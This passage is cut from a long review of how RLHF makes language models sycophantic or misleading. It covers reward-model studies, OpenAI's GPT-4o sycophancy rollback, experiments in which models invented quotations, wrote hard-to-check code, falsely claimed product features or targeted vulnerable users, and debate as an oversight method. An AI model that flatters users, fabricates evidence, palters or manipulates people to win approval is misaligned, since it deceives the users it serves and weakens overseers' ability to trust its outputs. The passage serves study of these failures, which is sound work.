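$$B > \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. This guarantee is fairly demanding. If probabilities range from 10% to 90%, a 60% preference for agreement meets the condition only when the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. A larger error doesn't remove the gap, but it leaves the outcome unproved. In one constructed case with four possible answers, $B$ is 0.32 and the learned reward nevertheless favors correction by 0.07.

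Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters favor supportive, face-saving answers, while others share the user's misconception. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that shifts in the rater's state may also cause bias. The formula treats all three alike, so we can't tell from a reward gap whether the raters lacked knowledge.

### What annotators and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a preference in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected from crowd-workers. They used GPT-4 to describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently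 among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but strong optimization can turn a preference that small into a large effect. In the simple model above, if raters preferred agreement 56% of the time, optimization at $\beta = 10$ would raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 83%.

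Sharma and colleagues also tested people with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd-workers chose between an answer that explained the user's mistake and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. The workers were judging replies to someone else and couldn't look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. The researchers had picked each persuasive answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so the result applies more to answers that heavy optimization might find than to those a typical assistant gave.

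The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, was trained on a mix of human and AI judgments and had similar weaknesses. It scored the persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time, although this may be partly because the endorsement was a fuller answer. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

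More recently, Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favor agreement with the user. They used prompts from Sharma and colleagues in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says he thinks so but isn't sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them all with three reward models trained on human comparisons. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

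Shapira and colleagues warn that style may explain part of this result. The instruction to support the user could produce a warmer or more assertive tone, and they did not control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt asked for the model's favorite color, which the user could hardly be wrong about. On most prompts, the reward models still scored correction above agreement.

### Whether optimization made real models more sycophantic

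Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the reward gaps predicted behavior by applying best-of-$N$ selection to answers from a different language model. As $N$ increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. The setup partly guaranteed this result, because the same reward model had sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the result does show that a gap measured on one model's answers carried over to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

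Sharma and colleagues found less consistent effects. Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy: changing an answer to match the user's guess, and repeating the user's mistakes. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. These mixed results are consistent with the covariance theorem, because optimizing one reward can make some behaviors more common and others less common, and the effect also depends on which answers are available to the optimizer.

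In another experiment, they instructed a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used different reward models to select the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers that the Claude 2 reward model selected were sycophantic. With an ideal reward model that always preferred truthful answers, the figure was about 25%. It was presumably not zero because, for some misconceptions, none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user. Both reward models chose from the same answers, so the difference of about 50 points came from the reward.

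### Users who rate their own conversations

The crowd-workers who judged the 266 misconceptions were assessing other people's beliefs, whereas a user who clicks a thumbs-up button is rating an answer to her own question. If the answer repeats her misconception, she has no reason to mark it down. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training becomes more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. They have not tested this. If they are right, whether raters are paid does not matter, because annotators who wrote their own prompts would have the same bias.

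Training on user feedback can also lead a system to treat different people differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

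So small a group can matter partly because the reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately. Suppose vulnerable users make up 2% of all users and prefer agreement 60% of the time, while the others prefer correction 60% of the time. If nothing in a conversation reveals which kind of user is present, the reward reflects the average preference, and training reduces agreement for everyone. But if the vulnerable users' messages reveal their group, each group gets its own reward gap. At $\beta = 10$, a system that initially agrees with 30% of false beliefs ends up agreeing with 96% of the vulnerable users' false beliefs and fewer than 1% of everyone else's. Its overall rate of agreement falls to about 2.6%, so a developer who tracked only that rate would see a large improvement.

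Williams and Carroll showed that training can discover such a strategy, but their users were simulated, so they could not measure how many real people would reward it. The best-documented case involving real users is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and started withdrawing it three days later (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

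OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Changes that are harmless separately could still combine badly. In an invented example, the primary reward scores agreement 0.6 points below correction, while user feedback scores it 0.4 points above. The base policy agrees 30% of the time, and $\beta$ is 10.

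| Reward | Total gap in favor of agreement | Share of agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | −0.6 | 0.1% |
| Primary reward plus user feedback | −0.2 | 5% |
| Primary reward at half weight | −0.3 | 2% |
| Primary reward at half weight plus user feedback | +0.1 | 54% |

Either change alone leaves correction well ahead. With both changes, correction falls behind, and strong optimization then pushes the model away from it, even though the users' preferences stay the same.

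OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to trust the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial had the same weakness as the training, since both measured whether users approved. Ignorance was only part of the problem, because OpenAI gave the expert testers' concerns less weight than the users' approval.

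The episode fits the amplification theory but does not separate amplification from other possible causes. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment of several simultaneous changes. It did not report how the model behaved with each change removed, so it is unknown how much of the problem came from user feedback.

### Sorting inherited, amplified and new errors

To distinguish these kinds of error, researchers need to measure the same model at successive stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 versions of openly available models from five lines of development. Each line began with a model trained only to predict text, which developers then fine-tuned on example answers. Most lines also included versions later trained on preferences.

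Yao and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability they gave each option. They distinguish a model's lead, which is how far its own answer is ahead of a wrong one in log-odds, from the push, which is how much a suggestion reduces that lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, if a model has a lead of 1 before fine-tuning and a user's wrong guess pushes it by 1.5, it switches. If its lead is 4 after fine-tuning and the same guess pushes it by 3, it keeps its answer. Counting changed answers would suggest that the model had become less sycophantic, even though the guess now moves it twice as far.

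This distinction helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from. Training after the text-prediction stage multiplied the models' leads by two to twenty, so a wrong suggestion in the question changed their answers less often. But the models still gave weight to suggestions. Every text-prediction model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong, and the released models kept the same order in 196 of 200 comparisons between suggestions. Deference to a claim in the question therefore comes largely from the text-prediction stage, like the popular misconceptions that models copy from text.

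In three of the five model lines, the released model gave much more weight to a professor's or user's claim than the text-prediction model it was built from. The other two lines, which both began with Meta's Llama 3.1, showed little change. How developers train a model seems to affect this deference, but Yao and colleagues could not determine which part of the training was responsible.

Abandoning a correct answer when someone objects without giving a reason comes closest to an error the raters did not already make. After a model answered correctly, the researchers said they didn't think the answer was right and asked whether it was sure. The text-prediction models mostly kept their correct answers, giving up no more than 20% of them at nearly every level of certainty. Released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least certain of, and between 6% and 52% of those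 they were most certain of.

Optimization for approval did not introduce this behavior in the models where Yao and colleagues could trace it. The behavior was already present after fine-tuning on example answers, a stage where the model learns by imitation and nobody rates its outputs. Later training on preferences reduced it in the Tülu 3 model family, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Approval might still have contributed indirectly, because developers sometimes take example answers from models already trained on human ratings.

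Researchers still disagree about the stage at which this behavior appears. Yao and colleagues cite Blank and colleagues, who found that most of the growth occurs during preference training, and Genadi and colleagues, who found that small text-prediction models gave in about half the time. Yao and colleagues' own measurements cover models that answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and most of those models have only seven or eight billion parameters. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and observe that the research does not test whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. Results labeled "sycophancy" may therefore describe different behaviors.

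These findings also affect how to read the amplification theorems, because in practice the base policy has usually been fine-tuned already. A habit of giving in to objections could therefore count as inherited in the theory even if the text-prediction model didn't have it.

The targeting that Williams and Carroll observed is a stronger candidate for an error that optimization itself produces. The vulnerable users supplied the approval, but nobody had to demonstrate how to identify them or what to tell them. The reweighting formula can produce such results only if the base policy already gives them some probability, because zero times any weight is still zero. This rules out little for language models, which give almost any text at least a tiny probability. At $\beta = 10$, an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million rises to about one half if it scores about 1.4 points above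 all the others.

Raters would almost never have seen such an answer in comparisons drawn from the base policy, so the reward model's score for it is largely a guess. A high score could be a reward-model error or an evaluator-limited failure, depending on what people would think of the answer. Finding that out requires showing them the optimized outputs.

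## What the experiments on convincing human evaluators show

A researcher can test whether training has made a system's wrong answers more convincing by taking questions whose answers she already knows and showing people outputs from before and after training, without telling them which is which. Wen and colleagues ran such a study, using about 150 hours of evaluators' time. They were looking for what they call unintended sophistry, in which a model gets better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong, without its developers intending this. Most earlier studies had produced misleading models deliberately, for example by instructing a model to deceive people or by fine-tuning it to write code with hidden flaws. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training would also produce misleading models. They found large effects, but a later reanalysis disputes whether their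 training was ordinary.

### Two tasks with known answers

The first task used QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the model saw the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, chose between them and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established which answers were correct. The second task used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

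Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters. For reading, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on example answers and arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on correct solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- **Task-specific reading reward:** a reward model that learned from 8,525 examples to predict people's verdicts on answers and their supporting arguments.
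- **General reading reward:** a reward model that learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit their own prompts and pick the better of two models' replies.
- **Programming reward:** 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers designed the third reward to imitate human evaluators, because they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the reward used two such tests. It correlated with the evaluators' ratings at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness correlated with the ratings at only 0.49.

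For the final comparison, 35 freelancers hired through Upwork judged the reading answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had the full passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had dismissed 20 other recruits during training, including some who agreed blindly with the model or appeared to be copying answers from ChatGPT. Each task had 250 questions, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

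Readers earned \$3 for a correct verdict and \$1.50 otherwise. Programmers earned \$9 for a correct verdict with full confidence and \$1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence they earned \$4 if correct and \$2 if wrong, and an unsure verdict always earned \$2. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage unsure verdicts, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. The warning is needed because a programmer whose verdict had a 50% chance of being correct would earn an average of \$5 by claiming certainty, \$3 by claiming 75% confidence and \$2 by admitting that she didn't know. But the same payments applied to outputs from before and after training, so they can't easily explain a difference between the two.

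### More approval without more correct answers

In all three settings, approval rose while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
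| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. But evaluators already approved 30–47% of the wrong outputs before training, a little under two-thirds of the final rate in each setting, so training added to a weakness that was already large.

Evaluators can err by approving a wrong output or by rejecting a right one, and the published figures allow a rough separation of the two. Let $a$ be the increase in wrong outputs approved and $b$ the increase in right outputs rejected, both as shares of all outputs. If correctness stays exactly constant, then

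$$a - b = \text{change in approval}, \qquad a + b = \text{change in error rate}$$

For programming, this gives $a \approx 14.4$ points and $b \approx 0$, so nearly all the new errors were approvals of faulty programs. For the general reading reward, $a$ is 8.4 and $b$ is −1.0. But for the task-specific reading reward, $a$ is 10.8 and $b$ is 4.8, so almost a third of the new errors were rejections of correct answers. Better persuasion can't explain those rejections. In that setting, training seems to have made it harder for people to recognize both correct and incorrect answers.

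Wen and colleagues checked two simpler explanations. The averages do not seem to come from a few gullible evaluators, since the error rate rose for 71% of individual evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. (With only ten programmers, the 90% result is barely statistically significant.) There was also no sign that evaluators made less effort with the trained model's outputs. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

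The researchers also trained models directly on true correctness and had people evaluate the outputs on 160 of the questions. This time correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved grew much less than before. This is evidence for the incentive view, because evaluators with the same time and tools made fewer of these mistakes when the models were trained on a different reward.

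This control's reading results are harder to interpret than its programming results. The model's reward depended only on the answer it chose, so nothing in training improved its arguments. Evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as withholding approval. A model that argues badly will mislead fewer evaluators even if those evaluators are no better at spotting errors. In programming, evaluators became more confident and their confidence tracked their accuracy more closely, which looks more like a real improvement.

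### How the outputs convinced people

Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more believable. One question asked what would happen if funds went to open-access journals. Both models defended the wrong answer, that publishers would receive more money. The original model used a general argument, while the trained model used invented quotations full of statistics. One evaluator wrote of the trained model's argument, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The statistics were about national economies and were barely relevant to publishers' income.

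The trained model also quoted real fragments of a passage selectively, so checking that a quotation existed did not always expose the mistake. Its arguments were more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model's fallacies were also subtler, such as a plausible but mistaken causal claim.

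In programming, faulty programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of the evaluator's three to five tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the dataset's tests, but its structure was clear enough for an evaluator to see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. The evaluator could not follow it, so they wrote three tests and approved it when it passed them all.

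None of this requires the model to recognize its own errors. Wen and colleagues looked for an internal sign of the errors using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears. Their probe detected the flawed programs with a score of 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%. Even a modified version of the probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

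The probe's failure makes sense if the trained model had only picked up habits that scored well. A sleeper agent switches between two ways of behaving, so a probe has a distinct state to find, but a model that writes every program in the same way may have no such state. The result would be the same if the model had a motive that this particular probe missed, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

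### Reward models that never saw the story

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup could explain much of this behavior. When they reran the reading task with the general reward, the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as they expected. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, with some choosing A and others B. The starting model that the original researchers had published already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

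A model that can work out the answers has no reason to do this, so Chandna and colleagues examined the code. They found that it gave the policy only the first 482 tokens of each passage, less than a tenth of the average passage's length. They then gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each passage and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o judged the information insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

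They also found that neither reward model saw any of the passage, only the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument. Such a reward model can learn what a good argument sounds like, but it can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't reliably recognize it, the main way to score higher was to make arguments sound better.

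Even a careful reader would have been unlikely to discover this from the original paper. An appendix table leaves the passage out of the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also leaves it out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it. The omission therefore looks like shorthand.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the setup for the general reward. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a model that can take in much longer texts. They also revised the prompts and had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original policy had answered first and argued afterwards. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, compared with a final accuracy of about 50% in the original experiment. The training reward rose along with accuracy.

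Because the researchers had changed several things at once, they ran an ablation that kept the new model and prompts but cut the policy's passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the story accounted for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the reward hacking in the original simulation was entirely due to the missing information. But the information was missing again in their ablation and accuracy still didn't fall, so something about the older model or its prompts must also have contributed. They accept that the ablation can't show which, and suggest that the original result is fragile in either case. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, because it excludes a policy whose reward rises while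 its accuracy stays at chance.

The reading model in the control trained on true correctness became more accurate. If that control used the same shortened passages, then they did not prevent all improvement. The model could have learned from the minority of questions that remained answerable, or from clues in the questions and options.

The reanalysis was narrower than the original study. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings and did not ask people to judge any outputs. Each corrected run took eight high-end processors about three days, which was as much as their academic budget allowed. In the programming setting, they found that the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. They did not rerun this setting, but said they would be somewhat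 surprised if these problems explained most of its effect.

They also accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They think this is clear in theory and has already happened in products whose developers trained on users' feedback. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often it happens when developers train on the judgments of hired annotators.

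### The original authors' reply

The version that Chandna and colleagues first posted includes a reply from the original authors. They describe the trained systems as model organisms, which are systems built with a fault so that researchers can study it. On this account, the reward models were flawed by design. The researchers never prompted the models to deceive people, fine-tuned them on deception or explicitly rewarded it. They argue that many ordinary rewards can be exploited, and that using one isn't the same as deliberately causing misbehavior.

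They also defend the setup as realistic, because common software for reinforcement learning shortens long inputs and many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who have too little time to check a long source. Judges in earlier research on supervising AI systems also lacked the full text, but Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, such as a debate between two sides and a tool that verified quotations.

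The reply is convincing about intentions, and what happened to the people in the test can fairly be called unintended. The researchers built a reward with a weakness, but nobody told the model to invent statistics or write confusing programs, and the people in the test were not part of training.

It is less convincing about realism. A hurried reader can still look up a quotation or skim for a name, but these reward models were not given the text needed to do either. The original paper also said its results arose from "standard, innocuous practices", which is a stronger claim than that a model organism can develop the fault. A company that trains on shortened texts might well get similar results, but that would be a reason to fix the inputs before drawing conclusions about human feedback in general.

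### Which error the experiments measured

None of the three training rewards was the judgment of the test participants. The table compares the information each reward was based on with the information the participants had.

| Setting | What the reward had to go on | What the human evaluators had | Where the error enters training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | Question, options, answer and argument | The same, plus the full passage for three minutes | The reward model and the designers' choice of its inputs |
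| Reading, general | Question, options, answer and argument | The same, plus the full passage for three minutes | As above, and the use of preferences that were not about correctness |
| Programming | Whether the program passed two simple tests | The problem, the program and ten minutes to test it | The designers' imitation of human raters |

On the reading task, an argument could earn a high reward even if its quotations were invented. Someone with the passage and enough time would have marked it down. During training, this was therefore a reward-model error, or a specification error if we blame the designers for their choice of the reward model's inputs. Human evaluators erred only later, when people who did have the passage approved the same kind of argument.

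Training had selected arguments that pleased a judge who could not check the passage, but they also persuaded people who could. This was probably because people had only three minutes to read a passage that might take a quarter of an hour. The reanalysis did not repeat the human study, so it doesn't undermine this finding. But the finding doesn't show that human weaknesses made the training go wrong. In the corrected run, better access to the facts was enough for training to improve accuracy, even though the reward model was still imperfect.

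The programming result comes closer to an evaluator-limited failure, because evaluators relied on a few simple tests and the designers built that habit into the reward. One could still call it a specification error, since the designers wrote a rule that differed from correctness and no person's rating entered training. The correlation of 0.59 doesn't settle the matter, because two measures can agree mainly by rejecting programs that obviously don't work, even if they approve different faulty ones. But the reward correlated with evaluators' judgments more strongly than true correctness did, which suggests that the reward captured some of their mistakes.

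The rise in approved faulty programs may also have occurred without the model learning to mislead evaluators. Suppose that 70 of 100 wrong programs fail an evaluator's simple tests and 30 pass. Training then fixes the simple cases in 20 of the 70 but leaves their harder errors in place. The evaluator now approves 50 of the 100, about the increase that Wen and colleagues observed, although 20 programs have improved and none has become worse. Her limits still allow the failure, but the model has not concealed any errors; training has only removed the kind that her tests catch.

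Some evidence suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Some of the trained model's programs passed fewer of the dataset's tests than the originals did, and its programs were harder to read, though the limit on program length could partly explain that. To separate these possibilities, researchers could collect ratings under the same conditions as the final test, give the reward model everything the raters saw, and check the resulting policy with new evaluators.

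### A shopping assistant that has the facts

In the reading experiment, the policy usually didn't have enough information to know that it was misrepresenting the passage. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the AI did have enough information. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without caring whether it is true. In the experiment, a simulated shop offers three products, and a customer wants a particular feature, such as a certain type of television screen. The customer sees only the prices. An AI assistant may also see whether each product has the feature.

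The researchers compared models before and after RLHF that favored immediate user satisfaction. For the cheapest product, they varied what the assistant knew and recorded how often it claimed the product had the feature. These results are for Llama 3 8B.

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
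| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 showed nearly the same change, making the claim 79.1% of the time without information and 70.9% of the time when the product lacked the feature. In one conversation, the customer needed an OLED screen, and two of the three televisions had no screen type listed. Before RLHF, the assistant said so. After RLHF, it said those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colors.

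Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They estimated its belief, $p$, from the probability it gave to a statement in a multiple-choice question, and recorded its explicit claim, $y$, as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |\,r(p,y)\,|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. An honest model has a correlation near 1 and a systematic liar has one near −1, so both score close to 0. A model whose claims don't depend on its beliefs scores close to 1. After RLHF the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become much more confused about the truth but had become less committed to reporting it.

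This goes further than the reading experiment, because ignorance can't explain a false claim about a feature that the model's instructions list as missing. It doesn't establish that the model wanted to please the customer, because a habit of saying yes would also weaken the link between belief and claim and raise the index. Indifference to the truth fits such a habit better than it fits deliberate lying, since a liar has to keep track of the truth to say the opposite.

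After training, more than 80% of replies received the highest satisfaction rating, a large increase. The assistant also made more unsupported claims and paltered more, misleading people with statements that were literally true. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each tactic reduced the value people got from their decisions. The estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while vague wording no longer did measurable harm.

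The effects were smaller on two broader sets of questions, where the same kinds of language became about 4 to 10 points more common. A language model did most of the labeling. People often disagreed about what counted as bullshit, but the model matched their verdict whenever at least 80% of them agreed.

The shop is also unusual because the customer can't see any features. Her satisfaction with a reply can therefore hardly depend on whether it is true, and every false promise is an easy case of deceptive inflation. Her false belief is an evaluator error, but the designers also made a specification error by choosing to reward her satisfaction before she could know whether it was justified.

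### When persuasion is the target

Researchers can also reward persuasion openly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which language models talked with 76,977 UK adults and tried to move each one toward an assigned position on a political issue. Participants reported their opinions before and after the conversation. No evaluator was responsible for judging whether the models' claims were true, so this was not a case of mistaken human approval. The experiments show how accuracy changes when a system succeeds at changing people's minds.

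In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one this model scored highest (best-of-$N$ selection). For two versions of Llama 3.1, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

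Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This did not measurably improve persuasion, and accuracy rose by 4.89 points. The result supports the incentive view, because selecting for persuasion reduced accuracy while copying persuasive examples did not. The comparison is imperfect, since the two methods also used different data and changed the models in different ways.

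Accuracy fell more when the researchers told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the most persuasive of the eight strategies they tried. With that instruction, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. Across the whole study, a language model with web search rated 81% of claims accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

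Models that made more checkable claims, whether true or false, tended to be more persuasive, and the falsehoods themselves do not seem to have been the cause. Across all conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate claims helped once they accounted for the total number of claims. When they told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

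The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive combinations thus made six to seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one. Selection for persuasion apparently favored replies with many claims, and the models were less accurate when they made more of them. A reward can therefore make a system less truthful even if it doesn't favor falsehoods themselves.

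## What changes when the evaluator is improved or the reward is changed

Each of the three views implies a different repair. If raters approve bad work because they lack knowledge, developers should inform them. If training on fallible approval rewards misleading outputs, changing what earns reward should help even if the raters learn nothing. If the designer chose the wrong target, she should choose a better one. A successful repair is therefore evidence about the cause, but only if it changes just one of these things. Most repairs change more than one, as the white lines in the robot-hand task did.

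### Debate and critiques

Debate is a scalable oversight method, one of several that help people judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, where nobody argues the other side.

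An opposing debater could have helped the rater who approved program A after two tests by telling her to try [−5, −2]. She would have seen the program fail within seconds, without having to think of the test herself. A consultant defending the program could instead have pointed to the tests it passes. A second model can give similar help without a debate by writing a critique that lists possible flaws in an output before the person rates it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors once tasks approach expert difficulty. But if developers reward the critic model for convincing people, it can also earn reward by describing flaws that don't exist.

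On the ignorance view, judges should do better after hearing both sides. The incentive view also predicts that rewarding a consultant for persuasion during training should make judges less accurate, while rewarding debaters for winning may make judges more accurate, because each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims.

Experiments with model judges support both predictions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Selecting for more persuasive debaters raised the judge's accuracy, while selecting for more persuasive consultants lowered it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters used more evidence from the text, while trained consultants repeated themselves more and adopted arguments that convinced the judge used in training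 but not other models. The judge started out equally uninformed in debate and consultancy, so its initial ignorance can't explain the difference.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) was the first study to find that debate helped judges on a realistic task. Its human judges answered questions about a passage they could not read. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied people who already held beliefs about the subject. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept a false statement about American policy toward them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each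 pair for three turns of up to 100 words, and the judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The gain from debate partly reflects a low starting point, since judges would reach 50% on a two-way choice by guessing. The final scores are a better comparison, and they differ by about 9 points. When judges instead answered a question about a related claim, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as transfer, but the change was not statistically significant. Combining several judges in a weighted vote gave the best result, 65.3%, up from 45.8%. The five human experiments had 507 participants, about 100 each.

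Presentation can also sway judges, apart from the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people who judged debates about detective stories. Manipulative presentation shifted their verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side using it, whether or not that side was right.

Both of these human studies tested whether debate helps judges, but neither trained the debaters, so they don't show what debaters would learn from the judges. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that used debate for training. Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking than with a standard method based on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that accuracy in mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debate also can't expose an error that neither debater recognizes.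 Another study cited by Carro and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Feedback after the consequences

A customer may be pleased with a shopping assistant until her new television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for her rating after that point. Letting real people suffer bad outcomes would be slow and sometimes unethical, so a world model simulates what the customer would decide and what would result. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback.

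In simplified notation, let $U(s)$ be the value of what the customer goes on to do if the facts are $s$. The two kinds of feedback are then

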